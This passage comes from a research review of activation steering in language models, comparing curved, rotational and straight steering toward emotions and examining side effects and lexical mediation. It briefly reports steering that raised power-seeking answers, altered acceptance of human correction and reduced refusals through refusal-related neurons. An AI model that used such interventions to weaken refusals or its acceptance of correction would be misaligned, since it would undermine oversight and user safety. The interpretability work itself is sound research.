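If α is 0, the activation does not change. Unlike in additive steering, the size and direction of the shift depend on the initial value of h.

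The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For each trait, they had a language model write several thousand pairs of responses, one flat and one strongly expressing the trait. They then compared curved steering with adding the difference between the two averages. Another language model scored the steered text for the trait from 0 to 100. The table shows the average increase in score over unsteered text.

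| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curved steering was slightly worse than or equal to straight steering on excitement and somewhat better on sadness. The average sadness rise of 100 points in Phi is hard to trust, because it means that every response went from 0 to 100, which suggests that the figure comes from very few responses. The researchers also mention a rise of 12 for the curved method and 17 for the straight one, but neither number appears in their table. Small differences in these results probably mean little.

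The advantage of curved steering was much clearer on multiple-choice questions about behaviour, where it did better than straight steering in seven of eight comparisons, compared with three of eight in the table above. In Llama, curved steering raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. In Phi, it raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1.

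The researchers suggest that open-ended responses involve many more dimensions, which affect the geometry. The way they measured success may matter too. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability of a single answer, much as in the weekday questions Wurgaft and colleagues used, while a trait score depends on a whole passage. As the model writes the passage, its steered words also become part of its input, which could amplify the effect of either method.

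The curved method also adapted less well to the emotions than to the other traits. The researchers measured the correlation between how hard it pushed an activation and how far away the paired response with the trait was. This correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness, but only 0.09 for sadness and 0.06 for excitement. In their artificial data, straight and curved steering performed about equally when the curvature was low. The emotion results fit the modest curvature that Choi and Weber measured, though the models are different.

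None of these tests distinguishes between the V and the circle. Each one steers from neutral towards a single trait, which is a straight path along one arm of the V or from the centre of the circle to its rim, so a straight push should work on either shape. The curve should matter only when steering from one emotion to another. A test of that would also need the judge to score coherence, since the claim is that a straight path damages the text.

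### Rotating from one emotion to another

Vu and Nguyen came closer to testing a curved path between emotions. Their method turns an activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that define the plane, and h_P is the part of the activation that lies in it, the steered activation is

h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same, and so does the length of the part inside it. Every activation ends up at the angle θ, wherever it started, so the method is a partial form of activation replacement. Increasing θ from 0 to 360 degrees traces a full circle.

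The experiment used two pairs of emotions, happiness with sadness and anger with calmness. At steering angles 10 degrees apart, the model answered a set of general instructions, and an automatic scorer rated the emotion in its answers. The happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose gradually until 140, and stayed high until it fell between 290 and 310. The anger score was high up to about 50 degrees, fell between 60 and 120, stayed low until 180, and then rose again.

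The example texts at intermediate angles were fluent. When asked how it was feeling, the model wrote at 0 degrees that it was numb. At 50 degrees it wrote about the beauty and sorrow of human emotion, at 100 it described a peaceful, sunny scene, and at 230 its answer was full of joy. The angry answers also had complete sentences and no garbled words, so steering towards anger can leave the text coherent. However, these are single examples, and the scorer didn't rate coherence.

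Two routes around the circle lead from sad to happy, and the text's happiness score changed at different rates along them. The change took 140 degrees on one route, but most of it happened within 20 degrees on the other. If happiness depended on only one direction in the plane, the score should rise and fall equally fast. The difference suggests that position along the second direction also matters, and that two routes between the same emotions can produce different text.

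This isn't evidence that emotions are arranged in a circle. One direction in the plane separates the two emotions, but the circle wasn't fitted to the centroids of a range of emotions, and any plane would have allowed the same rotation. Vu and Nguyen also didn't steer along a straight line between the same two endpoints, so we can't tell whether the curved route improved the text.

They did run a control for a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. When they rotated activations in a plane made from two random directions, five of the six models showed little or no effect, and the sixth changed erratically and often wrote incoherent text. Running the same control for emotions would show whether the gradual changes depend on the choice of plane.

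### What a valid path test needs

A valid test would generate text at several points on each route between the same joy and anger centroids. For free prose, overwriting the whole activation would erase the sentence in progress, so the researcher should replace only the part that the routes affect. If P projects an activation onto a small subspace that contains every route, and π(t) is the chosen point on a route, the model continues from

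h′ = (h − Ph) + Pπ(t)

If every route uses the same subspace, each replaces the same amount of the activation, so the amount replaced can't explain a difference in the text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B through a series of centroids for concepts like temperature and colour, with 5 to 10 intermediate points between each pair, and scored specific target tokens. A test of emotions could use the same method with joy, neutral and anger as the centroids, but have readers score whole sentences instead.

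Steering to both endpoints has to work before results from the points between them are informative. If setting the activations to the anger centroid produces garbled text, as full-strength steering did in LLaMA, then garbled text at the halfway point isn't evidence against the straight path. The researcher could try different layers and larger subspaces until steering to each endpoint reliably produced fluent text with the right emotion.

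The test also has to separate the effect of a route's shape from the effect of its distance from neutral. Suppose joy and anger are each a distance R from neutral, at right angles. The midpoint of the straight route is 0.71R from neutral, while the midpoint of the V-shaped route through neutral is neutral itself, where the model will almost certainly write fluently. The V-shaped route would therefore produce more coherent text at its midpoint even if coherence depended only on distance from neutral. To control for distance, the researcher could compare each point with others equally far from neutral, including points on the way to a single emotion and points in random directions.

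| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Straight line from joy to anger | Whether leaving the fitted shapes damages the text |
| Curve through neutral | Whether the text follows the V |
| Arc through higher arousal | Whether the text follows the circle |
| Detour through an unrelated point as far off the straight line as neutral is | Whether any detour has the same effect |
| Random points at matching distances from neutral | How much damage comes from distance alone |
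| No steering | How pleasant, aroused and coherent the text is to begin with |

Readers would need to rate arousal as well as valence and coherence. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 150 sentences per condition instead of 20, judging by how much the coherence ratings varied in Choi and Weber's joy conditions. The sentences should come from varied prompts, since 150 answers to "Write one sentence." would still test only one situation.

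The three routes have three intermediate points each and share two endpoints, which comes to 1,650 sentences before any controls. People could rate a sample from every point and an automatic scorer could rate the rest, provided its arousal ratings agree with theirs and it can recognise incoherent text.

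## Whether distances between emotions predict side effects of steering

Suppose an emotion map places sadness near anger and far from happiness. If the map reflects something the model uses, steering towards sadness should also raise anger, and it should lower happiness or leave it unchanged. A rise in emotions other than the target is called steering entanglement. Distances on the map should predict which other emotions rise.

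Suppose the model's score for emotion j is vⱼ · h, where h is the activation and vⱼ is a vector of length 1 that also steers towards j. Steering towards emotion i with strength α then changes the score for j by

α(vᵢ · vⱼ) = α(1 − ½‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²)

In this simple model, the distance between an emotion's vector and the target's vector alone determines the side effect. An emotion at distance 0 rises as much as the target. An emotion at distance √2 has a vector at right angles to the target's and doesn't change. An emotion at distance 2 has a vector pointing in the opposite direction and falls as much as the target rises.

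### Llama's ratings of short stories

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model read short synthetic stories, 2,500 for fitting the maps and 500 for testing. After each sentence, the researchers asked it to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, each in a separate question on a scale from 0 to 10. The recorded rating was the average of the 11 possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each. In one story, the happiness rating drops when a boy falls into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds a group of trapped creatures, and both reverse when he frees them.

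They also recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, without asking the model anything. A linear probe, which predicts a rating from a weighted sum of the activation's values, had a typical error of 0.09 on emotion ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

To make the maps, they applied UMAP, the neighbour-preserving method, to the 1,000 sentences rated highest for each emotion, once using the ratings and once using the activations. They then measured the straight-line distances between the emotions' centroids on each map. For comparison, they did the same with six genres and with an "arbitrary domain" of six loosely related concepts, including animals and magic.

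Distances on the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary domain. The 0.71 is a better baseline than zero, because the maps agreed that well even when the concepts had no common theme. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that even arbitrary concepts are related in these stories, since animals often talk, which involves magic. The activation map also reflects how far into the story a sentence comes, so happiness and sadness might be far apart on it partly because happy sentences tend to come at the end and sad ones in the middle.

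Distances between emotions on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with distances between the same emotions in human ratings of valence and arousal. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the work, describes emotions as lying along a curved structure in activation space. It illustrates the match with a plot of the human ratings beside a UMAP plot of the model's emotions. The resemblance between these two flat plots is evidence about how the emotions are arranged, but it can't show that the structure is curved.

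### The steering test

Bigelow and colleagues steered with either the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, or the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting sets of examples. Adding the probe vector at a single layer had no lasting effect, because later layers cancelled it, but adding it across seven layers worked. The mean-difference vector worked at one layer. It had smaller side effects than the probe vector but couldn't move the target rating as far.

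Both methods steer in a straight line, so they test distances on the map, not movement along a curve. The test measured how the model rated existing stories, but a model that rates a story as sadder under steering might not write a sadder one.

The researchers measured entanglement by comparing the change in the target emotion's rating with the average change in the other five emotions' ratings. This average can hide side effects, because a rise in anger and an equal fall in happiness cancel out. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering affects safety, avoids cancellation by squaring each change, but squaring removes the difference between a rise and a fall. Distance is supposed to predict that ratings rise for emotions near the target and fall for those far from it, so the test needs the signed change in each emotion's rating.

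Bigelow and colleagues did report the changes separately. Steering towards sadness raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. Across all pairs, the steering effect correlated with closeness on the ratings map at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, so distance accounted for about 42 and 18 percent of the variance. A linear model also predicted effects it hadn't been fitted to. Distance did not predict the side effects in the arbitrary domain.

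The arbitrary domain is the study's main control. It shows that not every map of six concepts predicts side effects, though the comparison isn't perfectly even, because steering in that domain affected the target less and had stronger side effects. The paper reports no steering with random vectors, which would show how much the ratings change when any vector of the same size is added.

The correlation of 0.65 probably overstates how well distance predicts side effects. In six of the 36 combinations of target and question, both are the same emotion, so the distance is zero and the effect is large if steering works at all. The calculation seems to have included these matching pairs. For genres, the paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.42, which is what a standard two-sided test gives for 36 combinations. Without the six matching pairs, the p-value would be about 0.02.

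The six combinations in which the steered emotion is also the one measured could strongly influence the correlation. Suppose steering raised every target by the same amount and never affected any other emotion. If the distances between different emotions had a standard deviation of half their mean, closeness and effect would still correlate at 0.63 over the 36 combinations. These six can't fully explain the result, because the arbitrary domain also has six such combinations and showed no useful correlation. Repeating the calculation with only the 30 side effects would show how much distance contributes.

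### Scores that compete

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, seem to have found the opposite of entanglement. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. For each emotion, they selected features that responded to words for it, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, then added the features' vectors and steered with the sum. The vector for fear in Gemma2-9B-IT combined 45 features.

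Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT each wrote one sentence for each of 400 neutral words, at steering strengths from 0 to 20. A classifier scored the sentences for six emotions and neutral. As strength increased, the targeted emotion's score rose for all six emotions in both models, while scores for neutral and the untargeted emotions generally fell.

Whether this counts against entanglement depends on the classifier, a version of the small language model DistilRoBERTa trained to recognise emotions in English. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used what appears to be the same classifier and described its output as a probability distribution over the emotion categories. The seven scores must therefore sum to 1, so when one rises, the others combined must fall by the same amount.

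Classifiers of this kind usually compute a raw score zₖ for each category and convert the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The next table shows what could happen to a neutral sentence under steering towards sadness if the steering also made it somewhat angrier.

| Category | Raw score before | Raw score after | Probability before | Probability after |
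|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Sadness | 0 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Anger | 0 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The raw score for anger rises by 2, but its probability falls by more than half because sadness rises further. The probability of anger can therefore fall even as the text becomes angrier. In *Wondering about dimensionality in emotion classification*, a forum thread about this classifier, a user asks whether a joy score of 97.7 percent means that a text is 97.7 percent joyful. According to the reply, the scores reflect confidence in each label, which differs from the amount of each emotion.

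Because the sum is fixed, a rise in sadness forces the other six categories to fall in total, but any one of them can still rise. Most of the unsteered sentences were neutral, so sadness and anger could both have risen while neutral fell. The results of Wu and colleagues therefore count against a very strong joint rise, in which anger kept pace with sadness, but not against a moderate one.

Wu and colleagues' vectors may also have had fewer side effects than most, because they chose features for specificity to the target emotion. A vector computed as a difference between means also includes whatever the target shares with neighbouring emotions.

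Their existing scores could still provide a test of distance. The softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

log(p_anger / p_fear) = z_anger − z_fear

In the table, this quantity goes from 0 to 2, so anger rises relative to fear. If distance predicts side effects, emotions near the target should lose less probability than distant ones.

The same problem affects any measure in which emotions compete. When researchers at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors, each vector lowered the probabilities of the other emotion words after "He feels". The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so a rise in one word's probability could cause these drops even if the other emotions didn't become weaker.

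### Separate ratings of the same texts

Diallo and colleagues scored the same steered texts with the classifier and with human readers. They steered an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B at every layer. To steer toward an emotion, they used its mean activation minus the average of the mean activations for the other emotions and neutral. The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, 190 people in all. They rated each of six emotions on a separate scale from 0 to 7, so they could rate a text as both very angry and very sad.

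The classifier's scores for untargeted emotions mostly stayed level or fell as steering became stronger, much as Wu and colleagues had found. Readers noticed more overlap between emotions. Steering towards anger raised their average anger rating from 0.91 to 3.10, but also raised their ratings for disgust and sadness, and for fear a little. Steering towards disgust raised their ratings for anger and, less consistently, for sadness and fear, while steering towards fear raised their ratings for sadness.

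The classifier detected one overlap, between anger and disgust. Steering towards anger raised its anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. A neighbouring emotion's score can evidently rise even when the scores compete, if the steered text resembles that emotion more than the target.

These results extend the evidence for entanglement from ratings of existing stories to text the model wrote. They are consistent with a map that puts negative emotions close together, but the study reports a pattern across emotions, not a correlation with distances in the model.

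Some of the overlap may come from the readers. Diallo and colleagues attribute it to human perception, in which unpleasant emotions tend to occur together. People might find disgust and sadness in any angry text, even if a person wrote it. Having readers rate human-written angry texts on the same scales would show how much overlap to expect without steering. Damage to the text is a smaller concern, since readers reported a similar pattern at a steering strength of 0.20, around where comprehensibility began to decline for most emotions.

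Another way to avoid competition is to ask the model about something other than emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steering towards anger or fear moved a model's judgement of a picture towards "dangerous", and steering towards happiness moved it towards "safe". Reversing the vectors reversed these effects, while answers about gender hardly changed. Anger and fear therefore share a side effect that doesn't depend on emotion labels, but one could have predicted it just from knowing that both are unpleasant.

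### Side effects that differ by direction

The distance between two emotions on a map is the same in both directions, so the map predicts that steering towards sadness affects anger as much as equally strong steering towards anger affects sadness.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that steering kinds of behaviour other than emotion often has side effects. They steered each of about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, in three models and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. A separate language model scored each behaviour from 1 to 4, so several scores could rise at once. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a reliable side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering with random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

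In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where steering towards each trait reliably changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects. The best of five measures of similarity between steering vectors explained only 23 percent of the variation in side effects.

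That is lower than the 42 percent for emotions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Ong and colleagues tested their predictions on behaviours left out of the fit and excluded each behaviour's effect on itself. Emotions might also be more symmetrical than behaviours like thoroughness. Bigelow and colleagues steered in both directions for all 15 pairs of emotions, so their data could show whether the effects in the two directions match.

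An asymmetry wouldn't be evidence of a curve. If aⱼ is the direction that determines the model's score for emotion j, and vᵢ is the vector that steers towards i, the two side effects are

α aⱼ · vᵢ and α aᵢ · vⱼ

These are equal when each emotion's scoring direction is the same as its steering vector, as in the simple model at the start of this section, but in general they can differ, even in sign. Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects with an entirely linear calculation. They estimated from unsteered text how a push changes on its way to a later layer, then calculated how far the result pointed along a probe for each behaviour. For the largest predicted effects, this gave the correct sign in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

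### Whether a flat map predicts as much

All six vectors could steer the model no matter how the map arranges the emotions, but the side effects should follow the distances only if the map places the right emotions near each other. Bigelow and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that sadness and anger are close in a way that affects the model's judgements.

The evidence that distances predict side effects may support little more than a division of emotions into pleasant and unpleasant. Grouping the emotions by distance put happiness and surprise in one group, and sadness, anger, fear and disgust in the other. Steering an emotion in one group had an average side effect close to zero on the other group. A single valence axis would produce much of this pattern. A test of the map's finer detail would measure whether distance predicts side effects among the four negative emotions alone,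 which differ less in valence.

The way the vectors were made also favours a match. Sadness and anger often have high ratings in the same stories, which brings their centroids together on the ratings map. It also makes their probes similar, because ridge regression, the usual method for such probes, calculates the weights for every emotion as

θ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

where Z holds the activations and y the emotion's ratings, both with their means subtracted. If the ratings for anger partly follow those for sadness, so do the weights. Steering along one probe then moves the score on the other. The experiment still shows that the later layers respond to these directions, which the ratings alone couldn't, but no curve is needed to explain why the side effects follow the map.

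A flat map would probably have predicted the side effects about as well. Distances on the human valence-arousal plane, which is flat, correlate at 0.93 with distances on the ratings map. If this correlation and the one between ratings-map distances and side effects used the same pairs, distances on the human plane must correlate with the side effects at between 0.33 and 0.88, with a midpoint of 0.60. Bigelow and colleagues didn't compare straight distances with distances along a curve.

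Such a comparison would need carefully chosen emotions. If neutral is at the vertex of a right-angled V, with a mild and a strong emotion evenly spaced along each arm, straight-line distances among the five points correlate at 0.96 with distances along the V. Almost any result that fits one set of distances would therefore fit the other. The difference is largest between the two strong emotions, at the tips, which are 1.41 arm lengths apart in a straight line and 2 along the V.

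Surprise would be a better test of the V against the circle. If its valence is close to neutral, the V puts it near the vertex, far from both fear and excitement, while the circle puts it near the top, between them. Steering towards surprise should then raise both fear and excitement only if the circle is correct. Diallo and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because readers' average surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18 when they steered with their surprise vector. Wu and colleagues' vectors did raise the classifier's surprise score, so the test could use them with separate ratings for each emotion.

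## Whether steering changes affect or only emotional vocabulary

An emotion map predicts how pleasant or agitated a steered text will be, but researchers can judge that only from the words the model writes. Steering a model towards joy might make it describe happier events in a happier tone, or it might just make words like "delightful" more likely wherever they fit. Most of the scores used so far would rise in both cases, so a high joy score doesn't show which happened.

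### How scorers measure affect

Two invented sentences show where scorers can go wrong. "The cheerful, wonderful committee happily rejected her appeal" has three pleasant words but describes something unpleasant. "He still sets two places for dinner" has no emotional words, but most readers would find it sad.

Because VADER relies on a dictionary, it would probably rate the committee example pleasant and the dinner example neutral. It would detect the whole change if steering only added loaded vocabulary, but would miss most of the change if steering made the events sadder in plain words.

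VAD-BERT, the other scorer that Sun and colleagues used, was trained on human ratings of whole sentences, so in principle it can detect that the committee did something unkind. But in ordinary writing, loaded words and strong feeling usually occur together, so a network can predict ratings fairly well from the words alone. Steering may break that link by making loaded words more likely where the context doesn't call for them. If shuffling the words of a steered text hardly changed its score, VAD-BERT was mostly responding to vocabulary.

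Language models can also act as judges. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the experience a passage describes from −3 to 3 and score its coherence separately. A judge instructed to rate the experience should do better on both invented sentences, but it has probably learned the same associations between words and feelings as the steered model.

Emotional vocabulary can also sway human readers. Choi and Weber's raters gave almost the lowest possible valence to text that was largely broken words and expletives. The text described almost nothing, so they must have been responding mainly to the words themselves.

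### What human readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues collected over 7,000 ratings from their 190 readers, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Before the study, each reader rated five descriptions of emotional events and had to identify the main emotion in at least three. The researchers told readers to rate the emotion that the text conveyed, not the one it provoked in them.

The table shows the average rating of the target emotion, from 0 to 7. The last column is the correlation between readers' average ratings and the automatic classifier's scores across the eight strengths.

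| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.10 | 0.758 |

For surprise, which steering didn't raise, the correlation was only 0.157.

Text quality began to fall at steering strengths between 0.15 and 0.20 for most emotions. The drop was largest for disgust. Readers' comprehensibility rating, also out of 7, went from 5.83 without steering to 5.70 at 0.15 and 2.77 at 0.35. Text steered toward joy or sadness became only slightly less clear, and only at the highest strengths.

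For disgust, fear, sadness and anger, more than half of the rise in the target emotion came after a steering strength of 0.15. Between 0.20 and 0.35, the disgust rating rose from 3.21 to 4.86 while comprehensibility fell from 4.97 to 2.77. Readers found the most disgust in texts they could barely follow, which suggests that they were reacting to disgusting words. Diallo and colleagues also found that the vocabulary became less varied over the same range. The increases up to 0.15 are better evidence of a change in tone because the texts were still clear, but they are much smaller, at 0.7 to 1.3 points.

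The agreement between readers and the classifier is less informative than it looks. The average correlation across the six emotions is 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement about quality, but the results section calculates it from emotional intensity. Each correlation compares eight averages that mostly rise with steering strength. A simple count of angry or fearful words would also rise and could correlate just as well. Comparing readers with the classifier across different texts at the same strength would be a harder test.

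Readers also differed a lot from one another. For emotions other than surprise, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging ten readers' ratings raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. For surprise, the average of ten readers reached a reliability of only 0.28.

The example texts show a change that the averages don't capture: steering altered the events described. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon at breakfast and board games after dinner. With the anger vector at 0.2, it wrote that the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford others, the mother washes everything by hand, and the father drinks beer in front of the television. The steered text contains few emotional words and no insults, so a scorer that only looked up words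 would have missed much of the difference.

The anger example is only one text, and many readers would call it bleak before they called it angry. The sadness example describes nearly the same family, again with two boys and a girl in old clothes. The model seems to have written a similar story for both emotions, which may be part of why readers saw sadness in text steered towards anger.

### Lexical mediation

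Sun and colleagues found that steering along the valence and arousal axes also changes how often models refuse requests and how often they agree with users' opinions. To explain this, they proposed lexical mediation, the idea that steering works by changing the probability of particular words.

A model chooses each word by comparing its final activation h with a vector uₜ for every token t in its vocabulary. These vectors are the model's output weights. The token's score is

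zₜ = uₜ · h

and a higher score means a higher probability. If steering adds αw to the final activation, the score becomes

zₜ = uₜ · h + α(uₜ · w)

The extra term depends only on the token and the steering vector. If the output vector for "wonderful" leans towards the pleasant end of the valence axis, steering towards pleasantness makes "wonderful" more likely whatever the sentence is about. Words then have positions on the valence-arousal plane, and steering favours the words that lie in its direction.

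Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern in 21 tokens that mark a refusal or an acceptance, such as "can't" and "Here". On average, the refusal tokens lie at −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, and the acceptance tokens at 0.012 and about 0. The averages differ, but they put the direction from acceptance to refusal at about 197 degrees, which is mostly valence, while Sun and colleagues report 256 degrees, mostly arousal. The discrepancy matters because arousal steering had the more consistent effect on refusals.

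The differences are also very small. If they are plain dot products, an arousal push of 0.30 at all 32 layers of Llama adds up to at most 9.6 along the axis, which would change the score gap between the two groups by about 0.07. The log-odds between them changed by more than 5. Llama rescales the activation before the output weights, but the rescaling would have to multiply the direct effect more than seventyfold to produce that change. Most of the effect must therefore come from how the later layers process the push.

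Steering may change refusals through neurons that promote refusal or acceptance tokens. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active. Sun and colleagues found the 50 neurons in the upper half of the model whose vectors best matched the output weights of the refusal tokens, and another 50 for the acceptance tokens. The refusal neurons leaned towards low arousal, while the acceptance neurons were near zero or leaned towards high arousal. Switching off the 50 refusal neurons reduced refusals by about 2 percent, and switching off 500 reduced them by about 5 percent. Switching off random neurons changed the rate by no more than half a percent. The refusal neurons therefore contribute to the behaviour but don't account for much of it.

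Sun and colleagues also tested steering with the scores of the marker tokens frozen while the model wrote. Steering changed the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points normally and by 18 with the scores frozen, which doesn't support their conclusion that freezing the scores removed the effect of steering. The frozen scores may have come from a steered first word, in which case some of the lexical effect remained.

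None of this evidence concerns words like "joyful" or "furious". Sun and colleagues come closest with a table of the words that intermediate layers would favour if the output weights were applied to them directly. Steering towards pleasant raised "nice" and "Amen", but also "unfortunately". Steering towards unpleasant raised "Warning" and fragments of computer error messages. The valence axis does influence vocabulary, though less neatly than a plane of words arranged by feeling would suggest. No one has yet tested whether it changes the tone of a story mainly by favouring emotional words.

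### Steering at the last layer

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* comes close to testing lexical mediation, although its purpose was practical. The researchers added emotion vectors to the final layer's activation, just before the output weights. No later layer can process the added vector, so apart from the final rescaling, it only adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score at each step. This is much the same as steering with a long list of favoured and disfavoured words.

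Steering still raised the emotion scores. The model answered questions about 80 everyday scenarios for each of eight emotions, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed the target emotion, from 0 to 100. The researchers also compared the meanings of steered and unsteered answers. They measured similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They also had a language model rate how consistent the meanings were. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

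| Strength | Emotion score | Similarity | Consistency of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.54 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.50 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.19 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The first row seems to compare each unsteered answer with itself. The model picked its words partly at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also have differed, and some of the drop from 1.000 to 0.918 may be ordinary variation. The further drop to 0.801 is easier to attribute to steering and shows that the strongest steering changed more of the meaning than the weakest. But lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean different content, because Sentence-BERT's vectors also reflect emotional wording.

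Steering worked better in 500 mental health consultations, where a small network set the strength for each case. Llama 3.1-8B's emotional richness score rose from 58.33 to 69.71, while its score for covering the necessary content stayed at about 76. These scores come from GPT-4o-style scoring, which isn't a substitute for a clinician's view. In one case, a user feels that life has become meaningless. The unsteered model explains that boredom is common and lists suggestions, while the steered model begins by acknowledging how exhausting the situation sounds.

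The researchers attribute the change to emotional words such as "exhausting" and "empty", but the reply also offers sympathy instead of advice. A fixed bonus for certain words can cause this shift because the model generates each word based on the text it has already written. Once it has written that something sounds exhausting, a list of suggestions follows less naturally. Steering can therefore act through vocabulary and still produce a real change of tone.

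The published equations for the steering vectors subtract each emotion's average shift from its individual shifts, then take the main direction of what remains. Most studies would use that average as the emotion direction. After the subtraction, every emotion's shifts average to roughly zero, so they couldn't form the separate clusters that the researchers plot. Their code presumably does something different. The scores may still be sound, but they are weak evidence about which geometric feature of the emotions produced them.

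### A mechanism or a rival

The version of lexical mediation worth testing is that steering directly raises the probability of emotional words and that any change in tone follows from those words. The broader claim that steering works by changing word probabilities can't be false, because those probabilities are a language model's only output and anything that changes its text has to change them.

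Lexical mediation could explain why the emotion map makes correct predictions. If the output vectors for words are arranged like the emotions, with "thrilled" near excitement and "gloomy" near sadness, then moving across the map shifts the model's vocabulary in the same order.

It could also make the map unnecessary, because at the last layer the effect on a word depends only on uₜ · w. These dot products would be enough to predict the vocabulary without fitting any shape. A curve could still matter at earlier layers, because the layers after them can respond to the activation's position.

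To separate the two, a researcher could remove the direct route. Let the columns of E be the output vectors of several hundred emotional words. The part of the steering vector that doesn't affect their scores directly is

w′ = w − E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀw

If steering with w′ at a middle layer changed the tone about as much as steering with w, the direct route would be a poor explanation. The later layers could still make emotional words more likely in response to w′, so the researcher should also forbid those words in the output and ask readers to rate the resulting text. The story about the poor family suggests that some of the tone would remain.

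### Valence without any change in the text

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* went further and kept every word the same. It first built a valence vector from short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were 56 passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. Most convey the feeling through events, such as code that works on the first try or a lift climbing towards the boss's floor, so the vector is less likely to represent only emotional vocabulary.

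They averaged each passage's activations at the model's middle layer and subtracted the unpleasant average h̄₋ from the pleasant average h̄₊. Then, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had done with their emotion vectors, they removed the main directions of variation among the neutral passages. They used the top ten, which form the rows of a matrix U:

v = (I − UᵀU)(h̄₊ − h̄₋)

In the main test, a model without steering wrote six short descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again and added the valence vector only during the passages about one zone, chosen at random. This left the text the same but changed the key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for each token and uses when it processes later tokens. The researchers then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would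 continue in.

They measured the choice by the log-odds of the two names,

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and compared m with its value when the model had read the same text without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, the steered zone became steadily more likely as the push became more pleasant, and less likely as it became more unpleasant. In one session, pleasant steering raised m from 1.78 to 3.53, which takes the odds from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

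Twenty-four random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects than valence. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence in the five models where the valence effect was reliable. It was not reliable in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Other checks rule out simpler explanations. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so steering did not just make the model more likely to name the steered zone. Most models could still reproduce the passages about as accurately when steered, which counts against damaged memory of the text as the cause, though Gemma and Mistral did worse at high strengths. The effect also appeared when the descriptions were replaced with repeated statements that the model was in a particular zone, each followed by an empty reply.

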